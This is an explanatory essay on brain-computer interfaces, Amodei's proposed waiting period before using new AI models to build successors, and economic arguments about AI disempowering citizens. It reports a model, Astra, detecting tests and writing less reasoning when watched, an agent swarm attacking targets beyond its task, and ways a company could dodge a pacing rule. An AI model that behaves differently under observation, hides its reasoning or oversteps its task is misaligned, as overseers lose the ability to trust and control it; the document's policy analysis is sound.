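*Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (Jude et al., 2026) reports the typing result. *A streaming brain-to-voice neuroprosthesis to restore naturalistic communication* (Littlejohn et al., 2025) describes work with a woman who had lost her speech after a stroke. The man who used his implant at home has a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain-computer interface for speech and cursor control* (Card et al., 2025) reports that the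 implant helped him keep a full-time job. These are wonderful results for the patients, but a healthy person would communicate faster by talking than with any of these implants.

### Why a faster connection may not help

Brain implants will probably get faster, but Zheng and Meister (2025) argue in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that this would make little difference to healthy people, because the brain itself is the slow part. They estimate that people think and act at about 10 bits a second across many activities, even though our senses take in about a billion bits a second.

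In one of their examples, an expert studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, so identifying one of them takes about 65 bits. A champion who studied it for 5.5 seconds took in about 12 bits a second, and the speed of his fingers didn't set this limit because he was only looking at the cube.

Musk and the two scientists therefore agree on the figure of 10 bits a second but disagree about its cause. If the limit comes from how slowly people type with their thumbs, an implant could remove it, but if it comes from the brain, most of the implant's capacity will go unused. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would still communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, so a telephone would work just as well.

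If a researcher takes 50 seconds to decide what to ask an AI system and 10 seconds to type the question, a brain implant that sent the question instantly would save only the 10 seconds, making her 1.2 times as fast. She would still have to understand the answer. Li and colleagues collected records of AI research agents, and the median record was just over a million characters long. At one bit per character and 10 bits a second, she would need about 30 hours to take in a record of that length. Most people read faster than this, but even at three times the speed she would need about 10 hours.

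Musk says that putting a thought into words loses much of it, and that an implant could send the original thought. He may be partly right. Zheng and Meister measure information by what people can do with it, so their measure gives little weight to a vivid mental image that doesn't change an action. A designer who could send the image directly might save an hour of explanation. But no trial has yet shown that an implant can transmit a complicated idea that the user hasn't put into words.

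A second answer is that the estimate of 10 bits per second misses much of what the brain does. In *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski (2025) argue that it leaves out unconscious control of the body, such as the constant corrections that keep us upright. An implant might use some of this capacity to control a robot arm smoothly. It is much less clear that the same capacity could help someone judge an experiment, which takes the kind of slow, deliberate thinking that Zheng and Meister measured.

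The most ambitious supporters would add computing power to the brain, so that the person thinks faster and communicates faster. This would avoid the limit, but the added computer would then do most of the thinking. If it would reach the same conclusions without the brain, the person contributes no more than before, even if the conclusions feel like their own. To contribute more, the person would need a way to refuse the computer's suggestions and a reason to do so that did not come from the computer.

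## Amodei's waiting period: slowing AI development so people can follow it

The alternative to speeding people up with brain implants is to slow AI development until people can follow it. Dario Amodei argued for slowing it in two essays in late 2026. His most concrete idea is a *waiting period*, a fixed time during which a company may not use a new model to develop the next one.

### Why Amodei wants to go slower

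In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gives two reasons for slowing AI development. The first is that AI had begun to help build its successors and, since about the summer, had been advancing drastically faster. The second is the July attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents went after targets unrelated to their task. The attack did little damage, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

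Amodei thinks it made little sense to call for a pause in 2023, as some people did, because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of 2023 could hardly act by themselves or deceive anyone, so studying them for those dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he thinks an extra year or two of this research, before models reach critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk.

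Under Amodei's plan, companies would keep training models, but more slowly. He also wants the public to have time to decide how to use AI. The Infobae column *Cuando la IA corre más rápido que el derecho* (2026) welcomes this but points out that it takes up little space in his essay, which is mostly technical and geopolitical.

### Five principles and a 14-day experiment

Part 2 followed on 30 November. Amodei again rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", and outlines a law for companies at the frontier, meaning those with the most advanced models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes much of the outline. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. The five principles are roughly these:

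1. Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test frontier models.
3. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly the access of an employee.
4. Companies would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
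5. The government could hold back models that reach certain levels of ability without matching safeguards.

Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they obey the new law.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Alignment, security and other safety work is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment, and Anthropic may lengthen it.

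The company also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* reports that no safety incident prompted the delay, and that it helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Anthropic will extend the delay if the work is not good enough by January.

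The six-week delay got most of the headlines but probably slows AI less than the 14-day rule would. Because research continues while the training run waits, Lifland estimates that the six-week delay pushes dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. If Anthropic kept the 14-day rule throughout the coming period of rapid progress, he expects it would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four weeks. A delay can be worthwhile without slowing AI much, and 18,000 repairs are a real gain if many of them were serious.

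### What a wait does to ten generations

The case for a waiting period is easiest to see in an invented example. Suppose an AI system takes 60 days to build its successor, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. Ten generations then take

60 + 30 + 15 + … + 60/2⁹ ≈ 120 days.

The tenth takes less than three hours, and nobody could study the ninth in that time. Now suppose all work stops for *w* days after each new model. The time for *n* generations becomes

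*T* = 120 × (1 − 1/2^*n*) + *n* × *w*.

Ten generations take about 260 days with a 14-day wait and about 1,020 days with a 90-day wait. The wait sets a minimum time between generations, which would otherwise shrink towards zero. A company can therefore get through at most 26 generations a year under the 14-day rule and four under the 90-day rule.

The wait adds less than a quarter to the length of the first generation and makes up nearly all of the time taken by the tenth. In effect, it deliberately restores the time that companies save by dropping human steps.

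A real rule would slow development much less than this, because researchers could keep using older models. Suppose each model works twice as fast as the one before, and researchers always use the best model that has finished its wait. The table shows how many days pass before they may use the tenth model.

| Wait after each model | All work stops during the wait | Older models carry on |
|---|---|---|
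| None | 120 | 120 |
| 14 days | 260 | 173 |
| 90 days | 1,020 | 364 |

When older models keep doing research, the gaps between generations shrink again. Under the 14-day rule, the tenth model appears less than two days after the ninth, because a model that has finished its wait can build several successors while the newer ones are still waiting. The rule therefore guarantees that every model doing research is at least 14 days old, but it guarantees 14 days between generations only if building each model requires its immediate predecessor.

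This may be why forecasters expect a wait to delay AI by months rather than years. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement, would delay fully automated AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock's estimate for superintelligence is similar. These figures come from models with many uncertain assumptions, and Lifland stresses that his results vary widely. He likes the waiting period but would make it longer.

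### What people would have to do during the wait

Amodei wrote on X that the speed limit is meant to "make sure humans stay in the loop of AI development" (reproduced in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough*, 2026). A wait that ends automatically does not ensure this, because the new model may start work on day 15 whether or not anyone has looked at it. People who can extend the wait are at best "on the loop", meaning that they can intervene but the model can start without their approval.

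Suppose a town council puts up a notice about a new building and gives residents 21 days to object. If nobody reads the notice, or the council ignores every objection, the wait delays the building by three weeks but gives residents no influence over it.

A wait would count as involvement only if it met at least three conditions. People would have to find out what the new model can do and how it misbehaves. The people responsible for it would have to understand how earlier models helped to make it, well enough to explain this without asking an AI. And somebody would need the power to keep the ban in place if the answers were bad. The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose could serve as the test, and the wait would continue until staff passed.

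Amodei's outline provides some of this. An agency could lengthen the wait, and evaluators inside the company could give it reasons to. But the wait expires by default, so an agency that is busy or short of staff will let the model through by doing nothing. A rule that required a signature would hold the model back until an official approved it, although a tired official may sign without reading, as the code reviewers did.

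One large advantage of a compulsory wait is that companies can study new models carefully without falling behind rivals. If there is no wait, a company that spends 30 days studying a new model falls 30 days behind a rival that skips the study. If both must wait 60 days anyway, the 30 days of study don't delay the careful company's release. It still has to pay the people who do the study, but it can't release the model sooner by removing them.

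### Who would judge, and how a company could cheat

Someone has to decide whether a new model is "significantly" more capable, whether a piece of research counts as safety work, and whether the company waited. Amodei leaves much of this to a "qualified agency". The obvious candidate in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests AI models. In June OpenAI proposed strengthening CAISI and having it measure recursive self-improvement. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of that plan, objects that the duties it lists form a sequence, in which some steps depend on others that OpenAI left out.

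CAISI lacks money. ChinaTalk's podcast discussion *ModelTalk* puts the agency's funding at $10 million, while Anthropic had just sold shares in an $81 billion offering. An agency that small would probably rely on the companies and their evaluators for most of its information. Zvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have given evaluators access, but not to everything an employee can see, because they have trade secrets to protect. He also thinks a company could probably satisfy any rule for risk reports with a report that tells the reader little.

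The exemption for safety work is another weak point. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, written by a software developer, points out that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capabilities research. The distinction is often unclear. Suppose engineers ask the new model why training sometimes makes its successors ignore instructions. The answer may make the successors safer, but also more useful and easier to train. In that case, the new model has improved the next one during the waiting period, even though nobody lied.

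A company that wanted to defeat the purpose of the rule would have other options:

- It could upgrade its model in ten small steps, none of them "significant" by itself. Lifland's estimates generously assume that every small improvement triggers a wait.
- It could do research with a nearly finished model before training officially ends.
- It could have the new model write a research plan as part of a "safety study" and let an older model carry it out.
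- It could spend the wait preparing a thousand experiments and start them all on the first day after it ends.

Preparing experiments might be legal, but it would teach nobody anything about the new model. An inspector could catch some of the other tricks with a log of which jobs used which model. *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Amodei doesn't say anyone will check the 14 days or publish such a log.

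Outsiders can't check the six-week delay directly either, since only Anthropic knew the original date. Some indirect evidence comes from the share prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, in which it told investors that it had recently delayed a training run by more than a month. A false statement there would have carried legal risk, so the same critic accepts that Anthropic postponed something.

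### Why companies rarely slow down alone

A company that holds a model back for a week gives its rivals a week to release a better one and take its customers, investors and researchers. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, argues that this pressure can keep companies racing even if they would all prefer a general slowdown. In 2025, OpenAI updated its safety rules to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

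Companies sometimes slow down on their own. OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks in the summer of 2026 after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. But these delays last weeks, and the company decides when they end. Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

Employees of frontier AI companies made much the same argument before Amodei did, in an open letter published in July 2026. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* prints it in full. The employees warned of "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. The letter had 1,224 signatures within about a day and later more than 1,300,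 and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, in case the world needs them. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so they were asking for less than many people assumed. This allowed people who disagreed about the danger to sign the same letter, but it also means we can't count the signatories as supporters of a 60-day wait.

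In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, identify three claims behind the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be seriously risky, and that having the option to slow down is a good way to deal with the risk. They think the evidence justifies preparing, but they are not sure that slowing down would be worth the harm it could do, such as delaying cures for diseases. Amodei feels this harm personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

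### China

Many critics object that if American companies wait, Chinese companies will overtake them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. It compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader. These companies train their models on the outputs of American ones and copy methods that others have shown to work, so they would have less to copy if American companies slowed down.

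The article concludes that the United States would lose part of its lead, but probably not all of it, by restricting the use of AI in AI research. A rough calculation supports this. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would mean a loss of three and a half to five months. If the United States lost all of that time and China didn't slow down at all, a lead of six or seven months would shrink by at least half, to between one and three and a half months. The estimates come from different models and could easily be wrong by as much as the remaining lead.

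Amodei replies that the United States' lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that the country can protect it by other means. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants tighter controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against the theft of models, and measures against unauthorised copying of their abilities.

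These replies work for a short wait but much less well for a long one. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress. No plausible American lead is that long, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If that failed, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing to China. A wait of 60 to 90 days will seem far too short to people who share his view of the risk, while others may find it hard to see why the lead is worth giving up.

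### Bad regulators and big companies

An agency with the power to stop a training run might block a harmless model, approve a dangerous one, or favour companies whose former employees it has hired. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland expects disputed judgements anyway because the science of measuring AI risks is so poor, but he would rather have the government make them than the companies.

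Some opponents would rely on the courts. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Donald Trump on AI, argues that product liability, which lets people sue the maker of a product that harms them, is enough. Amodei wants both liability and regulation. Liability is a weak deterrent against the worst outcomes because a company can't pay more than it has, and a lawsuit comes only after the harm.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues try to avoid the dangers of bad regulation. They would first define when automated research is likely to pose severe risks. The government would encourage companies to move resources away from the riskiest research only if they passed that point. They reject any measure that would systematically put more cautious companies at a disadvantage or concentrate power in a few. Their approach would not slow development if the severe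 risks never appeared, but it depends on noticing those risks in time, whereas a fixed wait could start today without anyone measuring them.

Large companies could also gain from the rules. *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that a company as rich as Anthropic can easily afford government tests, resident evaluators and a wait, while a smaller one trying to reach the frontier would have to pay for them with far less money. This seems right about the tests and evaluators. The wait is different because it delays a release, which hurts a company most when its newest model is much better than its older ones. If the law applied only to models that advance the frontier, a company still catching up might not have to wait at all.

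The same critic notes that Amodei's warnings have often appeared around the time of a product launch or a share sale. Part 2 appeared 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. This timing is a reason to check Anthropic's claims about itself, but it doesn't show whether a waiting period would work.

### Time without understanding

More time will not help if people lack the means to understand what they are studying. In safety tests that Rodriguez describes, Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour proved little. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it.

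Another 60 days with the same tools might not have changed the testers' answer. More time probably does let researchers build better tools, as Amodei would argue, including ways to see what happens inside a model. But such research takes years, and a wait of 60 to 90 days per model adds only a few months in total. During a short wait, people can mostly apply the methods they already have. If those methods don't work, testers need the power to keep the ban in place, which Astra's testers didn't have.

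### Where companies and governments stood in December 2026

OpenAI's Sam Altman said in September that he agreed with Amodei on the need to pace frontier AI development, and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators too. On 30 November, the day Part 2 came out, OpenAI said in a statement signed by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. The statement did not specify a threshold, a timetable or an enforcer.

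OpenAI also proposed a way to measure progress, as Zvi reported in early December. It published the *perplexity* of its base models over time. A base model is what a company has after the first stage of training, when the model has learned to predict text. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

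(1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*).

A lower perplexity means better predictions. If the model gives two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is √16 = 4, the same average uncertainty as choosing among four equally likely words.

A regulator could use perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, to decide when a model is "significantly" better and must wait. Perplexity keeps falling even after models get full marks on ordinary tests. But it doesn't measure what a model learns in later training, which may give the model much of its skill at research and hacking. All companies would also have to use the same secret text, because a model easily predicts text it has already seen. In *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier at all. According to Zvi's *Being Against Handoverism*, the computer scientist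 Boaz Barak thinks people need a cap on the rate of progress to stay in control, but he doesn't know a good way to set one.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk of xAI both expressed support for Amodei's September plan. Common Dreams judges that Amodei's November outline has more detail and clearer limits than anything OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI has proposed.

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, has been less forthcoming. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before Congress around the start of December and mostly said that he did not know or did not recall, according to reports that Zvi summarises. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists Nvidia among the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. A waiting period might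 hardly affect Nvidia's sales, since its customers would keep using their chips during the wait, but the limits on research computing that Lifland prefers could affect sales a great deal.

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. The two governments have since agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful in an emergency but doesn't slow AI development.

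Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further than Amodei and ban superintelligence permanently. Anthropic lobbied in October for less than Amodei asked for in November. Under a draft bill that Politico uncovered, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though an Anthropic policy lead soon said the company would change that part. Amodei has not yet named a bill or sponsor for the waiting period.

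## Oil states and automated economies: whether institutions serve people they do not need

A waiting period, like any other law on AI, protects people only while their government has a reason to enforce it. Governments now depend on their citizens for taxes, labour and soldiers. If AI reduces that dependence, people may have to rely on institutions that no longer need them. No government has ever been able to do entirely without its people, but governments that live on oil revenue need them less.

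### What oil does to accountability

A *rentier state* is funded largely by payments for a resource it controls, such as oil, rather than by taxes. Ross (2013), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, credits the modern meaning of the term to Hossein Mahdavy, who in 1970 applied it to states that receive large sums from foreigners. Mahdavy argued that these governments are less accountable to their citizens because they do not need to raise taxes.

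Suppose a school costs $100 million and will raise its pupils' combined lifetime earnings by $500 million. A government that taxes earnings at 25% gets $125 million back, so it profits from the school even if its ministers don't care about the pupils. A government that gets most of its revenue from oil and taxes earnings at 2% gets back only $10 million. It will build the school only if its ministers want the pupils to do well or the parents can make them build it.

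A review by Ross (2015) finds strong evidence that oil wealth helps authoritarian governments survive. No country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico moved successfully from authoritarian rule to democracy between 1960 and 2008. Until 1979, authoritarian states with and without oil were equally likely to become democratic. After that, those without oil were almost three times as likely. Ross attributes the change to the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries and rulers began to receive money that had gone to foreign companies.

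It is less clear that low taxes are the reason. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) tested this "rentier effect" alongside two other explanations. Some of the best evidence for it comes from an experiment with 1,863 villagers in the Blora district of Indonesia, which Ross describes in his 2015 review. Villagers monitored public officials more when they were treated as taxpayers, but not when they were treated as recipients of a windfall. But people who monitor village officials more closely may not go on to overthrow a dictator. Oil also makes power more valuable to whoever holds it, and oil revenue can pay for soldiers and police. If these effects matter more than taxation, citizens could lose influence even while the government still needs their taxes.

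Political scientists also dispute whether oil affects democracy. Haber and Menaldo studied changes within countries between 1800 and 2006 and found that increases in oil wealth did not make countries less democratic. They think something else may have produced both the oil dependence and the dictatorships. Andersen and Ross replied that the result reverses if the years after 1980 are analyzed separately, and that a few years of high revenue may matter much less than decades of it. Other scholars think that particular events in the Middle East and North Africa created what looks like a worldwide pattern. Prichard, Salardi and Segal, in *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy*, criticize earlier studies for relying on poor data. Ross reports that, with better data, they still found a large effect of resource revenue on the survival of autocracies. Ross is reviewing a dispute in which he has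 taken a side, but a pooled analysis of 29 studies also found that oil was bad for democracy.

Most of this evidence concerns dictatorships that stayed dictatorships, which matters a great deal for the comparison with AI. The evidence about democracies is mixed. Some studies find that oil makes them more stable, others find no effect, and a few find that it harms only poor democracies or those with weak institutions. Government revenue that doesn't come from taxing citizens can still corrupt a democracy. In Brazil, a 10% rise in federal transfers to local governments went with a rise of 10 to 12 percentage points in the corruption that random audits found. But the research gives little support to the idea that a new source of revenue would end democracy in a rich country.

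### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Norway's income per person was 40% below Denmark's in 1900 and 12% above it in 2006. *Mineral Rents and Social Development in Norway* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2011) attributes much of this success to the long-established democracy, efficient bureaucracy and strong labour movement that Norway had before it began producing oil in 1973. Many groups could stop a few people from seizing the oil money. VoxEU also emphasizes that Norway was a full democracy long before it found oil.

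Voters then influenced how the government spent the money. A few very high incomes raise the average above what most people earn, so most people gain more from public services than from tax cuts. Norway has good public health care and expensive petrol. Mehlum and colleagues contrast it with less democratic oil exporters, where politicians "bribe" influential groups with cheap petrol and neglect health care for the majority.

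Norway is therefore good evidence that oil money doesn't have to make a government neglect its citizens. It is weaker evidence about people whom an economy doesn't need, because Norway's economy still needed workers. Between 1970 and 2006 the share of adults in the labour force rose from about 65% to 80%, mainly because more women took jobs. The government had to obey its voters, but it also employed many of them and taxed their wages. Democracy doesn't guarantee a good result either. International IDEA's *Tackling the Resource Curse* gives only a cautious and qualified "yes" on whether democracy improves development in countries rich in oil, gas and minerals.

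Dictatorships with similar oil wealth can also treat their people very differently. *The Intelligence Curse* (Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, 2025) quotes Eibl and Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Each country earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor while the president's circle kept the oil money.

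Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt build a welfare state to prevent one, as Oman's did. So a government may serve people because it needs their work, because they can vote it out, or because they might overthrow it. Omanis had little influence through their work or votes, yet child mortality fell.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine argue that AI able to replace most workers would give governments everywhere the incentives of a rentier state. Companies would earn their money from AI systems, and governments would tax those companies instead of wages. If AI did every job the pupils in the earlier example could train for, their school would bring the government no revenue at any tax rate. Companies would have no reason to pay people, and governments would have no financial reason to educate them or support them through unemployment.

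They expect this curse to be stronger than the oil curse. Oil runs out, so a sensible ruler has some reason to develop other industries, while AI keeps improving. Oil states also need people to run their ministries and serve in their armies. If AI and robots can do that work too, and drones and surveillance can stop any uprising, rulers will no longer have the fear of revolt that helped people in Oman.

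The comparison with oil states leaves open who would buy what the machines make if nobody earns wages, because an oil state sells to foreigners and the world as a whole has none. Drago and Laine reply that the owners of land, energy and computing power can trade with one another and pursue their own projects, such as colonising Mars. This is coherent, but it works only if a few owners already hold almost everything.

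The Democratic Republic of the Congo gives Drago and Laine's argument little support. The country has more than $24 trillion worth of untapped minerals, and about 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But Ross found that oil is the only resource consistently linked with less democracy. Other minerals have a clearer link with civil war, which the Congo has had.

Drago and Laine also say that we will know the curse is taking hold when government revenues look more like those of states that live on resources. In 2022 the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, got 11.5% of its revenue from corporate taxes. By Drago and Laine's own figures, Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and the Congo about a third from mining. But we can't tell from such similar shares whether a country will end up like Norway or like the Congo, because they measure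 how much a government needs its taxpayers, not whether it has to obey them.

Drago and Laine accept part of this, since they think democracy is probably necessary to break the curse. Norway built its institutions before it found oil. If a country waits to build them until AI companies supply most of its revenue, its citizens may already have lost much of their bargaining power.

### Gradual disempowerment

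The intelligence curse concerns the incentives of governments and companies. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence over culture as well, even if no AI system attempts a takeover. They say people keep institutions responsive partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions can't function without human work and thought. They think we underrate this dependence because we have never seen an economy or a state without it.

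In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A café tries to sell coffee people like because its customers have money, and most of them have money because someone needs their work. If AI does that work, wages shrink, and people have less influence over what the economy produces. Strikes also lose force, because employers can replace strikers with machines.

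Culture has depended on people because ideas needed human minds to spread, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, recommend and increasingly read most of what circulates, an idea could spread because machines reproduce it easily, even if it does people no good. Kulveit and colleagues see an early example in "Sydney", an emotionally volatile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its conversations online, the posts became part of the training data for later models, and models from other companies could then adopt the same character with little prompting. The example is only partial, because Sydney did little harm and people spread the conversations for entertainment.

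Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers created more inclusive institutions because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A state that wanted skilled workers built schools, and one that wanted a motivated army had a reason to extend political rights. A government that can tax AI companies and defend itself with machines has less reason to do either.

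Losses in one of these areas can worsen losses in the others. Suppose a haulage company replaces its drivers with AI. The drivers' union loses members and can no longer pay for a campaign to keep human drivers. The company uses its higher profits to lobby for looser rules and advertise driverless lorries. Voters come to see human drivers as expensive and dangerous, and the next government repeals the law that protected the remaining ones. The drivers end up with less money, fewer allies and a weaker legal position, even though each decision looks reasonable to the people who make it. Some of the decisions may be right, since driverless lorries might well save lives.

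In a milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*, people stay comfortable while AI systems make a growing share of the decisions. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to get food or energy because machines outbid them. The researchers say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent this.

The argument explains well why a slow loss of influence would be hard to reverse, but it may give too much weight to usefulness. Democracies spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom do little paid work, probably in part because pensioners vote. But pensioners also have working relatives, and workers support pensions because they expect to retire, so pensioners' power may still depend on a society that needs most adults to work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI.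 If progress stalled while people were still better at some essential work, their bargaining power might last.

### Why wages can stay positive while labour's share disappears

Drago and Laine fear that most people would be unable to earn enough to survive. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, who also advises Anthropic on economics, reaches a less bleak conclusion in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that we develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning that we learn how to do every kind of valuable work with computers, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing without limit. At any given moment, though, computing power is still scarce and costs money.

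He divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck* work is essential to growth, because output can't keep growing unless this work also grows or becomes infinitely valuable. Energy production is a likely example. *Supplementary* work is everything the economy can grow without. For example, an economy could become a thousand times larger without more live concerts.

Restrepo proves that machines eventually do at least part of all bottleneck work, because the number of people is roughly fixed. If only people produced energy, for instance, the energy supply would soon hold back everything else, so it would be worth having machines produce it too. This limits what follows from the principle of comparative advantage, which says that even a worse producer should specialise in what it does relatively well, and which seems to suggest leaving one essential task to people. People could continue to work beside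 the machines and might keep some supplementary work to themselves.

An employer will pay a person because doing the same job by machine uses up computing power that could do something else. This gives human work a positive value and also limits what anyone will pay for it. In the long run,

wage ≤ computing needed to replace the worker × price of computing.

Restrepo measures the computing needed for the most demanding task the worker can do, since that is where the worker saves the most computing. Suppose a job requires 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that much computing costs $2 an hour. The wage can't stay above that, because an employer could buy the same work for $2. If the job requires 10¹⁷ operations a second, the ceiling is $200. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. At the same price, these would put the ceiling between $20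 and $2,000 an hour, so it might affect most workers or hardly anyone. The ceiling falls as computing gets cheaper, though in the model the price eventually settles above zero.

A wage of $2 an hour would not necessarily make someone poorer, because if machines could do every job at that rate, haircuts and meals would become much cheaper too. Restrepo shows that if labour and computing power are the only scarce resources, total wages can buy at least as much as they did before AGI. In his proof, he imagines a group of workers who could leave the AI economy and produce things the old way. They could earn their old wages by leaving, so in a competitive economy they would stay only if they earned at least that much. This result applies to workers as a group, and a translator could still lose most of her income while a plumber's rises.

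The proof fails when people need something else that is scarce. The workers who leave need land and energy, and AI companies may be willing to pay more for both. Restrepo answers that total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, and that "we own these other factors". But only some people own them. A landlord might gain more in rent than he loses in wages, while his tenant pays more rent and gains nothing. People could therefore go short of necessities in a rich economy, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

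Even if wages hold up, labour's share of income tends to zero. Let *Q* be the economy's computing power and *H* the computing power needed to replace all human work. Labour's share of income can then be at most

*H* / (*Q* + *H*).

Suppose people earn the most the model allows, say $100 in total. Their income stays at $100 while the rest of the economy grows.

| Computing power compared with human work (*Q*/*H*) | Total income | Labour income | Labour's share |
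|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 | $100 | 50% |
| 9 | $1,000 | $100 | 10% |
| 99 | $10,000 | $100 | 1% |
| 999 | $100,000 | $100 | 0.1% |

Restrepo puts the capacity of the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations a second, equal to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains on the estimates above. To match 8 billion brains, capacity would have to grow between 80,000 and 8 million times, which would take about 16 to 23 years at one doubling a year. AI could match human work much sooner if it needs less computing than a brain to do the same job, as a calculator does for arithmetic.

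How wages change along the way depends on what limits automation. If the main limit is computing power, wages adjust gradually and their total rises. If the limit is knowing how to automate a task, a company may automate it as soon as someone discovers how, and workers who were the only ones able to do it can lose much of their pay at once.

Fortune (2026) reported that Restrepo expects most human work to escape automation because it isn't important enough to replace. Restrepo himself claims only that much of today's work "may never be automated". Even if he is right, supplementary work can't provide steadily rising wages, because it survives by paying too little to be worth automating.

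### Votes, ownership and the demand for people

In the economy Restrepo describes, nearly all income goes to the owners of computing power, so how people fare depends largely on who owns it. A person with enough shares can live on them without having a useful skill. Restrepo suggests that governments could redistribute the gains as a universal income, or treat computing power as a public resource and share its returns.

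Norway already does something like this with oil. According to Drago and Laine, its national fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. If it paid out 3% a year, each person would get at least $9,000 without working. An AI fund on the same scale would prevent a great deal of poverty. But most people don't own much capital now, and a country would have to create the fund while its voters could still insist on it. Drago and Laine also warn that a country that taxes AI heavily to support its people might fall behind one that doesn't, which is a reason for countries to agree on such taxes.

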